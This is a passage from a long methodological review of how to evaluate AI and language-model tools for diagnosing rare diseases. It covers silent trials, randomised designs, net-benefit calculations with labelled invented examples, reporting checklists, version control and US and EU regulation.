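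| Patients | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 5.5–17.4% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 2.6–15.7% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 3.7–37.9% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 3.0–7.4% |

The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of cases. More than half were sudden deaths, many of which may have no single-gene cause, and without them the yield would be 9% (16 of 176). A hospital should therefore compare its yield with that of the group most like its own patients.

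People outside the project had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses. These seven are good evidence that the model finds real answers, since it reached the same conclusions without access to them, but they benefit families less. Only 11 of the 376 cases (2.9%, interval 1.6% to 5.2%) gained a diagnosis that nobody had made before.

The study had no comparison group, and ordinary reanalysis also solves some old cases. *Exome sequencing (ES) of a pediatric cohort with chronic endocrine diseases* reports that a first analysis solved 32 of 106 cases, and that reanalysis two years later solved five of the remaining 74, or 6.8%. These patients differed from those in Boston, many of whose cases had already been through several rounds of expert review. Still, a yield of about 5% is not by itself evidence that the model added anything.

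The model probably helped in at least one case. It noticed a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 in a child with early psychosis, connected it with the child's heart, immune and developmental problems, and suggested that a stretch of DNA was missing, although the data did not list this deletion. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion, which a program that only ranks listed variants could not have suggested.

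A control arm would show how often this happens. Reanalysis doesn't change the patient, so every case can go through both methods. One team reruns the hospital's usual software with up-to-date databases, another uses the language model, and reviewers assess all the leads without knowing which team produced them. Suppose the results for 376 cases were as follows.

| | Ordinary reanalysis solves it | Ordinary reanalysis fails | Total |
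|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves it | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Model fails | 3 | 355 | 358 |
| Total | 12 | 364 | 376 |

The model's yield is still 4.8%, but it adds only nine diagnoses (2.4%) to what the hospital would have found anyway. The model made six more diagnoses than ordinary reanalysis, but this difference could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. A study meant to rank the two methods would need more cases.

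The two teams should also record how long they spend on leads that come to nothing. According to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026), the model took about six to ten minutes per case. The researchers did not measure how long the experts then spent reviewing its leads. If the experts had spent half an hour on one lead per case, the review would have taken 188 hours, or about ten hours per diagnosis.

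They may have needed less, because the model's stated confidence helped them decide where to look first. In solved cases, its average confidence score was 85.6 when it was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. But reviewers who can see the score may search harder for evidence in favour of a high-scoring suggestion and dismiss a low-scoring one too quickly. In a controlled study, they should record their own verdict before seeing it. According to Spichak, Boston Children's Hospital plans to measure time, cost, false positives and changes in care.

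### Silent running

In silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the model runs on the cases of current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. It is the first design that tests the model on patients as they arrive, when their notes are incomplete and they have no diagnosis.

A model's performance can drop sharply on live patients. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than chance. Nobody was harmed, because no doctor saw the predictions. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age range and in the balance of left and right kidneys, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live patients.

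A language model that reads notes could fail just as suddenly if a hospital changed its letter templates or started scanning referrals as images.

Silent running is practical even in a busy hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted length of stay for all 1,052 admissions to a children's heart service over six months and stored every prediction without anyone seeing it. Silent running can also be easier to get approved. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the hospitals could approve the work as a service evaluation because the software did not influence care.

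*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for such studies and wide variation in how researchers report them. A sensible minimum is to enrol consecutive patients, fix the model version, and store each input and output with the time the model ran. Researchers should also set the length of follow-up in advance.

To avoid verification bias, researchers then give the full assessment to every flagged patient and to a random sample of the others. Suppose a model runs silently on 10,000 new patients and flags 200, of whom 40 turn out to have a rare disease. The researchers also assess 500 of the 9,800 unflagged patients and find five with a rare disease. The model therefore missed about 5/500 × 9,800 = 98 patients, and its sensitivity is about 40/138, or 29%.

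This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only five cases. The 95% interval for 5 out of 500 is 0.4% to 2.3%, or between 42 and 227 missed patients, which puts sensitivity between 15% and 49%. The positive predictive value, 40/200 or 20%, is much more precise. A hospital that mainly wants to know how much work the alerts would create can get a good answer from a short silent run, but measuring sensitivity requires a larger sample of unflagged patients.

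Hiding the model's output from the treating doctors creates an ethical problem when the output includes a treatable disease they have missed. If the output for a weak infant includes Pompe disease, waiting a year to see whether that was correct would be indefensible. The protocol should name an independent doctor who checks the output for a short list of urgent, treatable diseases and can alert the clinic. Researchers can still estimate the model's accuracy after an alert, because its answer was recorded beforehand. But the alert changes the date of diagnosis, so they should exclude these patients from any estimate of how long usual care would have taken.

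A silent run can't show that patients would benefit from a model, even if the model performs perfectly. Doctors might have been about to test for the diseases it identifies, or they might ignore its answers. *AI as an intervention* treats silent runs as a way to measure how a model behaves, and relies on randomised trials to measure its effect on patients.

### Live use without a comparison group

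Many hospitals start using the software straight after a silent run, or without one. Using it at least shows what happens between an alert and a diagnosis. In *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*, Buendia, Shankar and colleagues (2022) followed MendelScan's alerts through a group of English general practices. MendelScan used coded rules for 76 diseases and no language model, but the steps after an alert would be much the same.

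| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| Records searched | 68,705 |
| Flagged | 227 |
| Still plausible after review by the company's doctors | 75 |
| Report sent to the practice | 36 |
| Feedback received | 28 |
| Disease judged a reasonable possibility | 9 |
| Test result known | 4 |
| Suspected disease confirmed | 0 |

The company's review removed 152 of the 227 flagged patients, mostly because another recorded diagnosis explained the features that triggered the alert. Most of the later losses had little to do with the algorithms' accuracy. The pandemic and a reorganisation of the practices prevented 39 reports from being sent, and agreeing on how to share the data took almost a year. Four negative results are too few to show that the software is inaccurate, since the true share with the disease could still have been as high as about 53%. The practice took 10 to 30 minutes to review each report.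 Among the 152 patients who already had a diagnostic code for one of the 76 diseases, the algorithms flagged 18 for the right one, which suggests a sensitivity of about 12%.

Planners who expect 200 alerts to produce 200 assessments will end up with a trial that is much too small. They should run a pilot to estimate the loss at each step between alert and assessment.

ThinkRare has had far better results, with 21 diagnoses among the children referred to the genetics clinic in Ottawa because of its alerts. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those children would have been referred a few months later anyway. The CHEO Research Institute is now helping three other Canadian children's hospitals adopt the algorithm. Each hospital could randomly choose which alerts to show at once and which to show after six months, since three hospitals are too few to compare with one another.

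### Randomising patients, clinics or start dates

Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so a later difference in diagnoses is probably due to the model. Researchers can randomly assign individual patients, whole clinics, or the dates when clinics start using the model.

Randomizing individual patients is the most efficient design. The software runs on every patient, but doctors see only a random half of the diagnosis lists, so the comparison group also serves as a silent run. A trial of flagging software needs to include only flagged patients, because the software changes nothing for anyone else.

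The weakness is contamination, which occurs when patients in the comparison group get some of the benefit. A doctor who learned about a disease from one patient's list may recognise it in the next patient, or may simply paste the notes of a comparison patient into a chatbot. If a share c of the comparison patients benefit as much as the model's own group,

observed difference = (1 − c) × true difference

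and the number of patients needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c)². With c at 10%, the trial needs 23% more patients. Researchers should ask doctors which tools they used for each patient, but leave everyone in their assigned group. Patients whose doctors turned to a chatbot are probably the puzzling ones, so removing them would make the groups unlike each other.

Assigning whole clinics prevents doctors from applying what they learn from one patient's lists to another patient, although they can still use chatbots. But patients at the same clinic resemble each other, so the trial needs many more patients. It also needs a reasonable number of clinics, or one unusually good clinic could decide the result. Web Health Network's *Validation of the Utility of Rare Disease Intelligence Platform* lists a completed multicentre cluster trial of an AI platform for rare diseases, which suggests hospitals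 are willing to take part in this kind of study.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually gets the software, and chance decides the order.

| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics in group A | Without | With | With | With |
| Clinics in group B | Without | Without | With | With |
| Clinics in group C | Without | Without | Without | With |

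Clinics like this design because they all eventually get the software. Its main difficulty is that the months with the software come later than the months without it. If sequencing became cheaper during the trial, diagnoses would rise everywhere, and the software would appear to have caused the increase. The analysis must therefore adjust for time by comparing clinics in the same half-year. In this example, only months 7 to 18 include clinics both with and without the software. Updating the model in month 13 would also mean that clinics had used two different index tests.

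CAPTURED, a British trial of rare-disease algorithms, uses this design. The Health Research Authority's *CAPTURED V1.0* describes a plan to enrol 500 general practices over five years and test up to ten algorithms. According to OPRI's *Harnessing Specialised Algorithms To Detect Rare Disease in UK Primary Care*, the first programme covers rare bone disorders and uses software from Mendelian, which makes MendelScan. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Channelling Algorithm Proficiency To Understand, Recognise and Elucidate Disease* explains that an algorithm first finds patients who probably have a particular disease, typically with a likelihood of 60% or more. The trial then gives practices, in random order, the patients' names, a medical review, a diagnostic test and help with referrals.

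The trial will show whether this package produces more diagnoses than usual care, which is what a health service most needs to know, but it can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the extra help. A 60% likelihood is very ambitious, given that MendelScan's median predictive value was 3.1% in earlier research. The test results will therefore be a useful check on the algorithms' estimates.

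The main outcome is flawed as worded. According to Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, it compares the rate of diagnoses made "as a direct result of the intervention" in one group with the rate of all positive diagnoses in the other. Someone would have to judge which diagnoses the intervention caused. Counting every diagnosis in both groups would avoid that judgement, because the difference in rates between randomised groups already estimates the intervention's effect. The registration lists October 2030 as the expected date for the main results.

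Another registered trial is much quicker but uses only written cases. In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Peking Union Medical College Hospital plans to have 150 doctors diagnose some cases with its own AI system and others without it. The trial improves on RaDaR's by including patients without a rare disease. The main outcome is whether the right diagnosis is among the doctor's first three, according to Syfrah (2026), so the trial will not show what happens to patients.

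### Outcomes and late diagnoses

The most natural outcome is the time from randomisation to a confirmed diagnosis. Counting from the first symptoms would add years that the model could not have influenced. Researchers must include the many patients who will still have no diagnosis when the trial ends. Suppose each group has 100 patients and 24 months of follow-up.

| | Without the model | With the model |
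|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed in month 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Diagnosed in month 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Diagnosed in month 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Diagnosed in month 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Never diagnosed | 70 | 55 |
| Average time to diagnosis, diagnosed patients only | 8.0 months | 10.4 months |
| Average time without a diagnosis, all patients | 19.2 months | 17.9 months |

The group with the model was ahead in diagnoses from month 4 onwards, but its average time to diagnosis looks worse because it includes the nine hardest cases, which nobody solved without the model. The last row corrects for this by counting 24 months for every patient who never got a diagnosis, and it shows that the model shortened the average time by 1.3 months.

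Some patients will turn out to have a common disease, and a few may die before they are diagnosed. Standard survival methods would treat these patients as if they might still be diagnosed with a rare disease, which exaggerates the share of rare diagnoses. Researchers should instead use a method for competing events, which treats a rare disease, another explanation, death and no answer as separate outcomes.

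The trial should count the tests ordered, including invasive ones such as biopsies, as well as the time to diagnosis, because a model can speed up diagnosis by prompting doctors to test far more. It should also count wrong diagnoses, which a panel can identify at the end by reviewing every recorded diagnosis without knowing which group the patient was in. Changes in treatment matter most to many patients, but they will be less common than diagnoses because many rare diseases have no specific treatment. A trial large enough to detect a difference in diagnoses may therefore be too small to detect one in treatment.

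### A worked protocol

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps geneticists at the first appointment. Five clinics take part, each like the invented one described earlier, which enrolled 380 patients in six months and confirmed a rare disease in 42% of them within a year.

Every child referred with a suspected genetic disease is eligible, unless they have already had sequencing or have a known diagnosis. Enrolling by referral rather than by disease makes recruitment much easier, because a genetics clinic sees suitable patients every day. This addresses the scarcity of eligible patients, which is one reason Chen and colleagues argue that a trial in routine care could take years.

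At the end of the appointment, the geneticist writes down the diseases they suspect and the tests they would order. The model then reads the referral letter and notes and lists five diseases. Within each clinic, a computer randomly assigns each child's list to be shown to the geneticist or hidden. The geneticist makes the final choice of tests. The model stays the same throughout the trial, so an openly available one is safer because a company can't withdraw it halfway.

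The main outcome is a confirmed rare disease within 12 months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 42% to 50%, the number needed in each group is

7.85 × (0.42 × 0.58 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.08² ≈ 605

or 1,210 in total. Allowing for 10% contamination raises this to 1,494, and allowing for a loss of 10% of patients raises it to 1,660. The five clinics could enrol that many in just over five months.

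Assigning whole clinics would take far more patients. With 100 patients per clinic and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so the trial would need about 3,600 patients at 36 clinics, before allowing for any losses. Assigning individual patients needs fewer people unless contamination exceeds about 42%.

After 12 months, every child who still has no diagnosis gets genome sequencing, whichever group they were in. The results don't count towards the main outcome, but they show how many genetic diseases went undiagnosed in each group. The panel reviews all diagnoses at 24 months. The main analysis keeps every child in the assigned group, even if the geneticist never opened the list. Suppose 747 children in each group complete the first year.

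| Within 12 months | List hidden | List shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease confirmed | 314 (42%) | 366 (49%) |
| Genetic and biochemical tests | 1,600 | 1,850 |
| Wrong diagnosis recorded | 15 | 24 |
| Treatment changed after diagnosis | 60 | 78 |

The difference in confirmed diagnoses is 7.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 12.0. The doctors ordered 250 more tests for 52 more diagnoses, or nearly five extra tests per extra diagnosis. The differences in wrong diagnoses and in treatment could be due to chance, so the report should give their intervals rather than describe the model as safe.

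The trial's staff also lost track of 83 children in each group. If 42% of the missing children in each group had a rare disease confirmed elsewhere, the difference would shrink only to 6.3 points. At the extreme, if all the missing children in the hidden-list group got a diagnosis and none in the other group did, the result would reverse. Tracing even half of the missing children through national records would therefore improve the trial's credibility more than any refinement of the statistics.

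## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

In the worked trial, showing geneticists the model's list led to 52 more diagnoses and 250 more tests. To decide whether that is worth it, a hospital has to judge how bad a needless test is compared with how good a diagnosis is, which accuracy figures don't measure.

### What false alarms and misses cost

A false alarm usually leads to a test, often sequencing, which may also require samples from both parents. The family may worry for months while it waits, and a specialist spends time that another patient needed. Sequencing can also reveal variants of unknown importance, which lead to further tests. The worst result is a wrong diagnosis. A child wrongly recorded as having Marfan syndrome might give up sport and take heart medicine for years, while nobody looks for the real cause of the symptoms.

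If a model misses the disease, the patient loses the benefit of an earlier diagnosis. That benefit is greatest when a treatment works best early. In Pompe disease, infusions of the missing enzyme can slow muscle damage but can't reverse most of it, so a year's delay matters.

A diagnosis still helps when there is no treatment, but it helps less. OpenAI describes a woman from the reanalysis project whose muscles began to weaken when she was 9 and who got her diagnosis just before she turned 28. It brought her some closure, but her form of the disease is so rare that doctors know little about its long-term course.

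### Net benefit

Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. It starts from a threshold t, the lowest chance of disease at which a test is worth ordering. Suppose that testing a person with the disease does an amount of good B, and testing a person without it does an amount of harm H. At the threshold the two balance:

t × B = (1 − t) × H, so H/B = t/(1 − t)

With a threshold of 10%, H/B is 1/9, so the doctor would accept nine needless tests to find one patient. Each false alarm therefore counts as a ninth of a true positive:

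net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / patients assessed

Suppose software assesses 10,000 patients referred with muscle weakness, 1% of whom have a particular treatable disease. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, it flags 80 of the 100 patients with the disease and 495 of the 9,900 without it. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts as a ninth of a true positive, so the net benefit is 80 − 495/9, or 25 per 10,000 patients. This is as good as finding 25 patients with no false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, each false alarm counts as a quarter of a true positive, and the net benefit falls to 80 − 495/4, or about −44.

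The hospital could also test nobody or test everybody. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 patients.

| Threshold | Test those flagged | Test everybody | Test nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| 1% | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 25 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 20% | −44 | −2,375 | 0 |

The sign changes between 10% and 20% because the flagged patients' chance of disease (the positive predictive value) is 80/575, or 13.9%. Testing them is better than testing nobody only if that chance exceeds the threshold. Testing everybody is better still if the unflagged patients' chance, which is 20/9,425, or 0.2%, also exceeds the threshold. So testing only the flagged patients is the best of the three options for any threshold between 0.2% and 13.9%.

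The right threshold depends on the disease and the test. A cheap blood test for a treatable disease might be worth ordering at a 1% chance of the disease, whereas a muscle biopsy for an untreatable one might not be worth it at 20%. Researchers should ask doctors and patients for their thresholds before anyone sees the study's results, and report net benefit across the range of thresholds they give.

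Small errors in estimating specificity can change the decision. If the true specificity were 93%, the software would raise 693 false alarms, and the net benefit at a 10% threshold would fall from 25 to 3. A two-point fall in sensitivity would lower it only to 23. The decision also depends on prevalence. In a hospital where 0.5% of referred patients have the disease, the net benefit would be about −15, so the software would do more harm than good.

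The less sensitive of two programs can also have the higher net benefit. A program with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% has a net benefit of 49 at the 10% threshold, nearly twice that of the first program. At a 1% threshold, the first program has the higher net benefit, 75 compared with 59.

The same reasoning applies to the trial with the geneticists. If 52 of the 250 extra tests produced the 52 extra diagnoses, the other 198 were needless. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 52 − 198/9, or 30 per 747 children. But the confidence interval for the extra diagnoses ran from about 14 to 90. If the true number were 14, 236 tests would be needless and the net benefit would be −12. The nine extra wrong diagnoses, if they weren't due to chance, would lower the net benefit further. So the trial could show convincingly that the model increases diagnoses and still leave some doubt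 about whether to use it.

### Judging a study on paper

These calculations are only as accurate as the sensitivity and specificity that go into them. Readers can check a published study with two tools, one covering what researchers should report and the other covering how far the design may have distorted the results.

The first is STARD-AI. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) developed it with more than 240 experts and other stakeholders, and describe it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It adds 18 new or modified items to a 2015 checklist for diagnostic tests in general, and it remains the current version. Researchers have to state the index test's intended use and users, how they developed it, and how they found the patients. They also have to tabulate the test's results against the reference standard, and state whether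 the data contain the mix of disease expected in the intended population. A study that includes only patients with a rare disease can't supply the full table, and its researchers would have to state that the data lack the expected mix.

The checklist has no item specifically on prompts, training cut-offs or search tools, but it requires enough detail for others to replicate the test, so a careful team would describe all three.

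Attaching *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* to a paper doesn't guarantee that the paper is complete. One team filled it in for a study of sound recordings and left nine entries blank, including those for sample size, the study protocol, funding and commercial interests.

The second tool is QUADAS-3, which Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published in February 2026 to replace the widely used QUADAS-2. They designed it for systematic reviews, but a hospital can use it on a single study. The reviewer first describes the ideal trial for the question, then judges how far the real study may depart from it in four areas. The table applies these areas to diagnostic models.

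| Area | What to check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Did the researchers enrol everyone who arrived, including people without a rare disease? | Patients with thin records left out |
| Index test | Did they fix the version and threshold in advance, and block leaks? | A search tool that can find the test patient's case report |
| Target condition | Did they establish the diagnosis independently of the model? | A panel that sees the model's list first |
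| Analysis | Did they account for every patient and for clustering? | Unflagged patients dropped because nobody sequenced them |

In the first three areas, the reviewer also judges whether the study applies to the question. A flawless study of children in a genetics clinic may still not apply to adults seeing a family doctor.

QUADAS-2 gave one judgement per study, while QUADAS-3 requires one for each accuracy estimate. The change suits diagnostic models because one paper often reports results from very different sets of patients, as with RareAlert's two tests.

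A clearly reported study can still be poorly designed. Zhao and colleagues reported clearly how many Xinhua patients they had left out for incomplete information, but DeepRare's published recall still covers only patients with more complete records. A case-control study could report every STARD-AI item and still greatly overstate a model's specificity. Reviewers should therefore use the checklist to find the facts about a study, then judge its design separately.

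### When the model changes

Companies have often replaced a model by the time researchers publish a study of it. OpenAI states that models newer than the one in the reanalysis project will need their own evaluations.

A hospital should lock the whole system it evaluated, including the model version and any library of past cases. This is easiest with an openly available model run on the hospital's own computers. For a commercial model, the contract should guarantee a dated version and advance notice of its withdrawal. A model that searches the live web can't be fully locked, because the pages it finds will change.

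To judge a new version of the model, the hospital needs a private retest set built from the records of its own unpublished patients. Each record should include only the information available at the point when a doctor would consult the model. The set might have 200 patients with the disease and 1,000 without it.

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the disease | 160 (80%) | 164 (82%) |
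| Flagged, without the disease | 50 (5%) | 80 (8%) |
| Net benefit per 10,000 referred patients (threshold 10%) | 25 | −6 |

This hospital should reject the new version, even though the company could truthfully advertise it as more sensitive. The gain in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but the rise in false alarms probably isn't. If the new version alone flagged 60 people without the disease, and the current version alone flagged 30 others, the 95% interval for the increase in the false alarm rate is roughly 1 to 5 percentage points.

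The hospital should tune prompts on patients outside the retest set. Every few months, it should add recent patients to that set and remove any whose case has been published.

The hospital should decide in advance which changes require more than a retest.

| Change | Evidence needed before use |
|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Retest set |
| Retest results outside the agreed margin, even if better overall | Silent run on new patients |
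| New kind of input, patient or use | New accuracy study |
| Doctors see the answer earlier or in a different form | New trial with doctors |

Repeating a randomised trial for every model version is impractical. The worked trial has its final review of diagnoses at 24 months, and its model would be old by then. The hospital can keep using that model, or assume that the benefit carries over to a newer one that does at least as well on the retest set. The assumption is reasonable if doctors see the same kind of output, but it could be wrong if the new version's mistakes are more persuasive. The hospital could check whether they are within weeks by running a short trial with planted errors.

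US regulators already accept a similar idea. When a manufacturer first applies for approval, it can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020. A plan is harder to write when another company controls the underlying model.

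### Monitoring when the diagnosis comes years later

Even a locked model can become less accurate as patients, notes and medical knowledge change. The hospital can detect some problems immediately, but it may not learn of a missed diagnosis for years.

The number of flags is available immediately. With 1,000 referrals a month, the example software should flag about 58 patients. If only chance affects the number, it should fall between 43 and 72 in about 19 months out of 20. If the software flags 90, something has changed, perhaps the template for referral letters. A steady number is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the software could be flagging the wrong 58 people.

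Test results for the flagged patients arrive within weeks or months. After a year, the hospital would expect to have flagged about 690 patients, of whom 96 would have the disease, for a predictive value of 13.9% (95% interval about 11.5% to 16.7%). The whole interval is above the 10% threshold, so one year is enough to confirm that the flags are worth following up.

Sensitivity takes much longer to measure, and early estimates are too high. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 patients who have the disease, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Doctors confirm the disease in those 80 within months, but diagnose only 5 of the 20 missed patients within a year and 10 within three years. Apparent sensitivity is then 80/85, or 94%, after one year and 80/90, or 89%, after three. A hospital that compared an old version after three years with a new one after one year would see an improvement of five points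 even if both versions were equally sensitive. It should compare versions after the same length of follow-up, and fully assess a random sample of unflagged patients each year to get an earlier estimate.

A hospital can learn more from late diagnoses if it stores each patient's frozen record with the model's answer. When a diagnosis arrives, the hospital can check the old answer and also run the current version of the model on the same record.

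People disagree about who should do this work. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want US regulators to make developers responsible for safety and performance. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". Developers know when they have changed a model, but only hospitals and health services learn the patients' later diagnoses, so a contract needs to require both to share this information.

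### What US regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals from laboratory tests. The law firm Frier Levitt explains that, to qualify, software must also let doctors review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

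The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* concludes that software is probably exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and makes its reasoning clear. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that gives a doctor a single diagnosis.

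A model that reads clinic notes and suggests five possible diseases to a geneticist, with reasons, could reach US clinics without the FDA reviewing its accuracy. A model that also analyses sequencing data might not be exempt. Software that advises patients or their carers is generally a medical device, according to the CITI Program, a provider of research training.

Requiring a model to show its reasons is sensible but a weak safeguard, because doctors in the CORA study often abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one. An exemption from review is therefore not evidence that a model is safe, and a hospital using an exempt model has to do its own evaluation.

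The requirements for software that does count as a device are still unsettled. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI, the category that includes language models. In August, the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it said was not guidance and did not set out what evidence it would expect.

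The paper does show that the FDA is leaning toward requiring more evidence the more independently the software acts and the more serious a wrong output would be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes two stages of testing before approval. The first uses standard test questions and datasets. The second, clinical confirmation, could include tests on past patients' data, silent running or prospective studies. Covington notes that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, not just the underlying model, so a language model's high score on a general medical exam would not be enough.

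According to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), the FDA received hundreds of comments before the October deadline but had not set a policy by early November. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### What European regulators require

The European Union is stricter. Almost all medical device software falls into at least Class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. Software in that class needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The manufacturer must present clinical evidence for the software's intended purpose, but the law sets no minimum sensitivity or number of patients.

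Software that needs that assessment is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Act leaves the rules on clinical studies to device law but requires manufacturers to validate accuracy and robustness, according to Mondaq. NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) also lists duties on data quality, human oversight and monitoring after sale. For medical devices, these duties were due to apply from August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. Until then, a diagnostic model mainly has to satisfy device law.

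The rules may change again before that date. The European Commission has proposed limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, wants a single approval process under device law, while the European doctors' association CPME (2026) wants the AI Act to keep applying as it does now.

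### Approving sooner or waiting

The case for faster approval is that, while trials run, patients go without a tool that might help. Patients in the European survey already waited an average of 4.7 years for a diagnosis. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed rules could delay access to useful tools, though it adds that rules can be too lax as well as too strict.

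A model could save only part of the delay in diagnosis. In RaDaR's replay, the average lead was about 4% of the total delay. Hospitals also have good reasons to wait before deploying a model. Doctors with RaDaR gave confident wrong answers more often than doctors without it, and few studies have measured how models affect patients with common diseases. A hospital that adopts a model everywhere also loses the comparison group that could show whether the model helps.

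An invented calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the example software works as expected, with a net benefit of 25 a year for 10,000 patients, and a 30% chance that its true specificity is only 90%, with a net benefit of −30 a year. A study will reveal which is the case, and the hospital will then use the software only if it works as expected. The table gives the expected net benefit over five years.

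| Policy | Study takes one year | Study takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| Use it for everyone at once and never check | 43 | 43 |
| Wait for the study | 70 | 35 |
| Use it for a random half until the study ends | 74 | 48 |
| Use it for everyone at once, and learn as much from monitoring | 79 | 61 |

Waiting is much better than unchecked use if the study takes one year, and worse if it takes three. The last row shows the trade that the FDA is considering, which is to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. It works here only because monitoring is as informative as the study and the hospital stops using the model if monitoring reveals a problem. If monitoring revealed the problem only half the time, the values in the last row would fall to about 61 and 52, and a one-year randomised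 study would be the better choice.

Early use with monitoring suits software whose main risk is false alarms that a quick, safe test can resolve, because the hospital will soon see how many there are. When software gives doctors a list of diagnoses, the main risk is that they become confident in a wrong answer and stop looking, which monitoring could take years to reveal. A hospital that wants to start using such software now should at first show doctors its lists for only a random half of patients.
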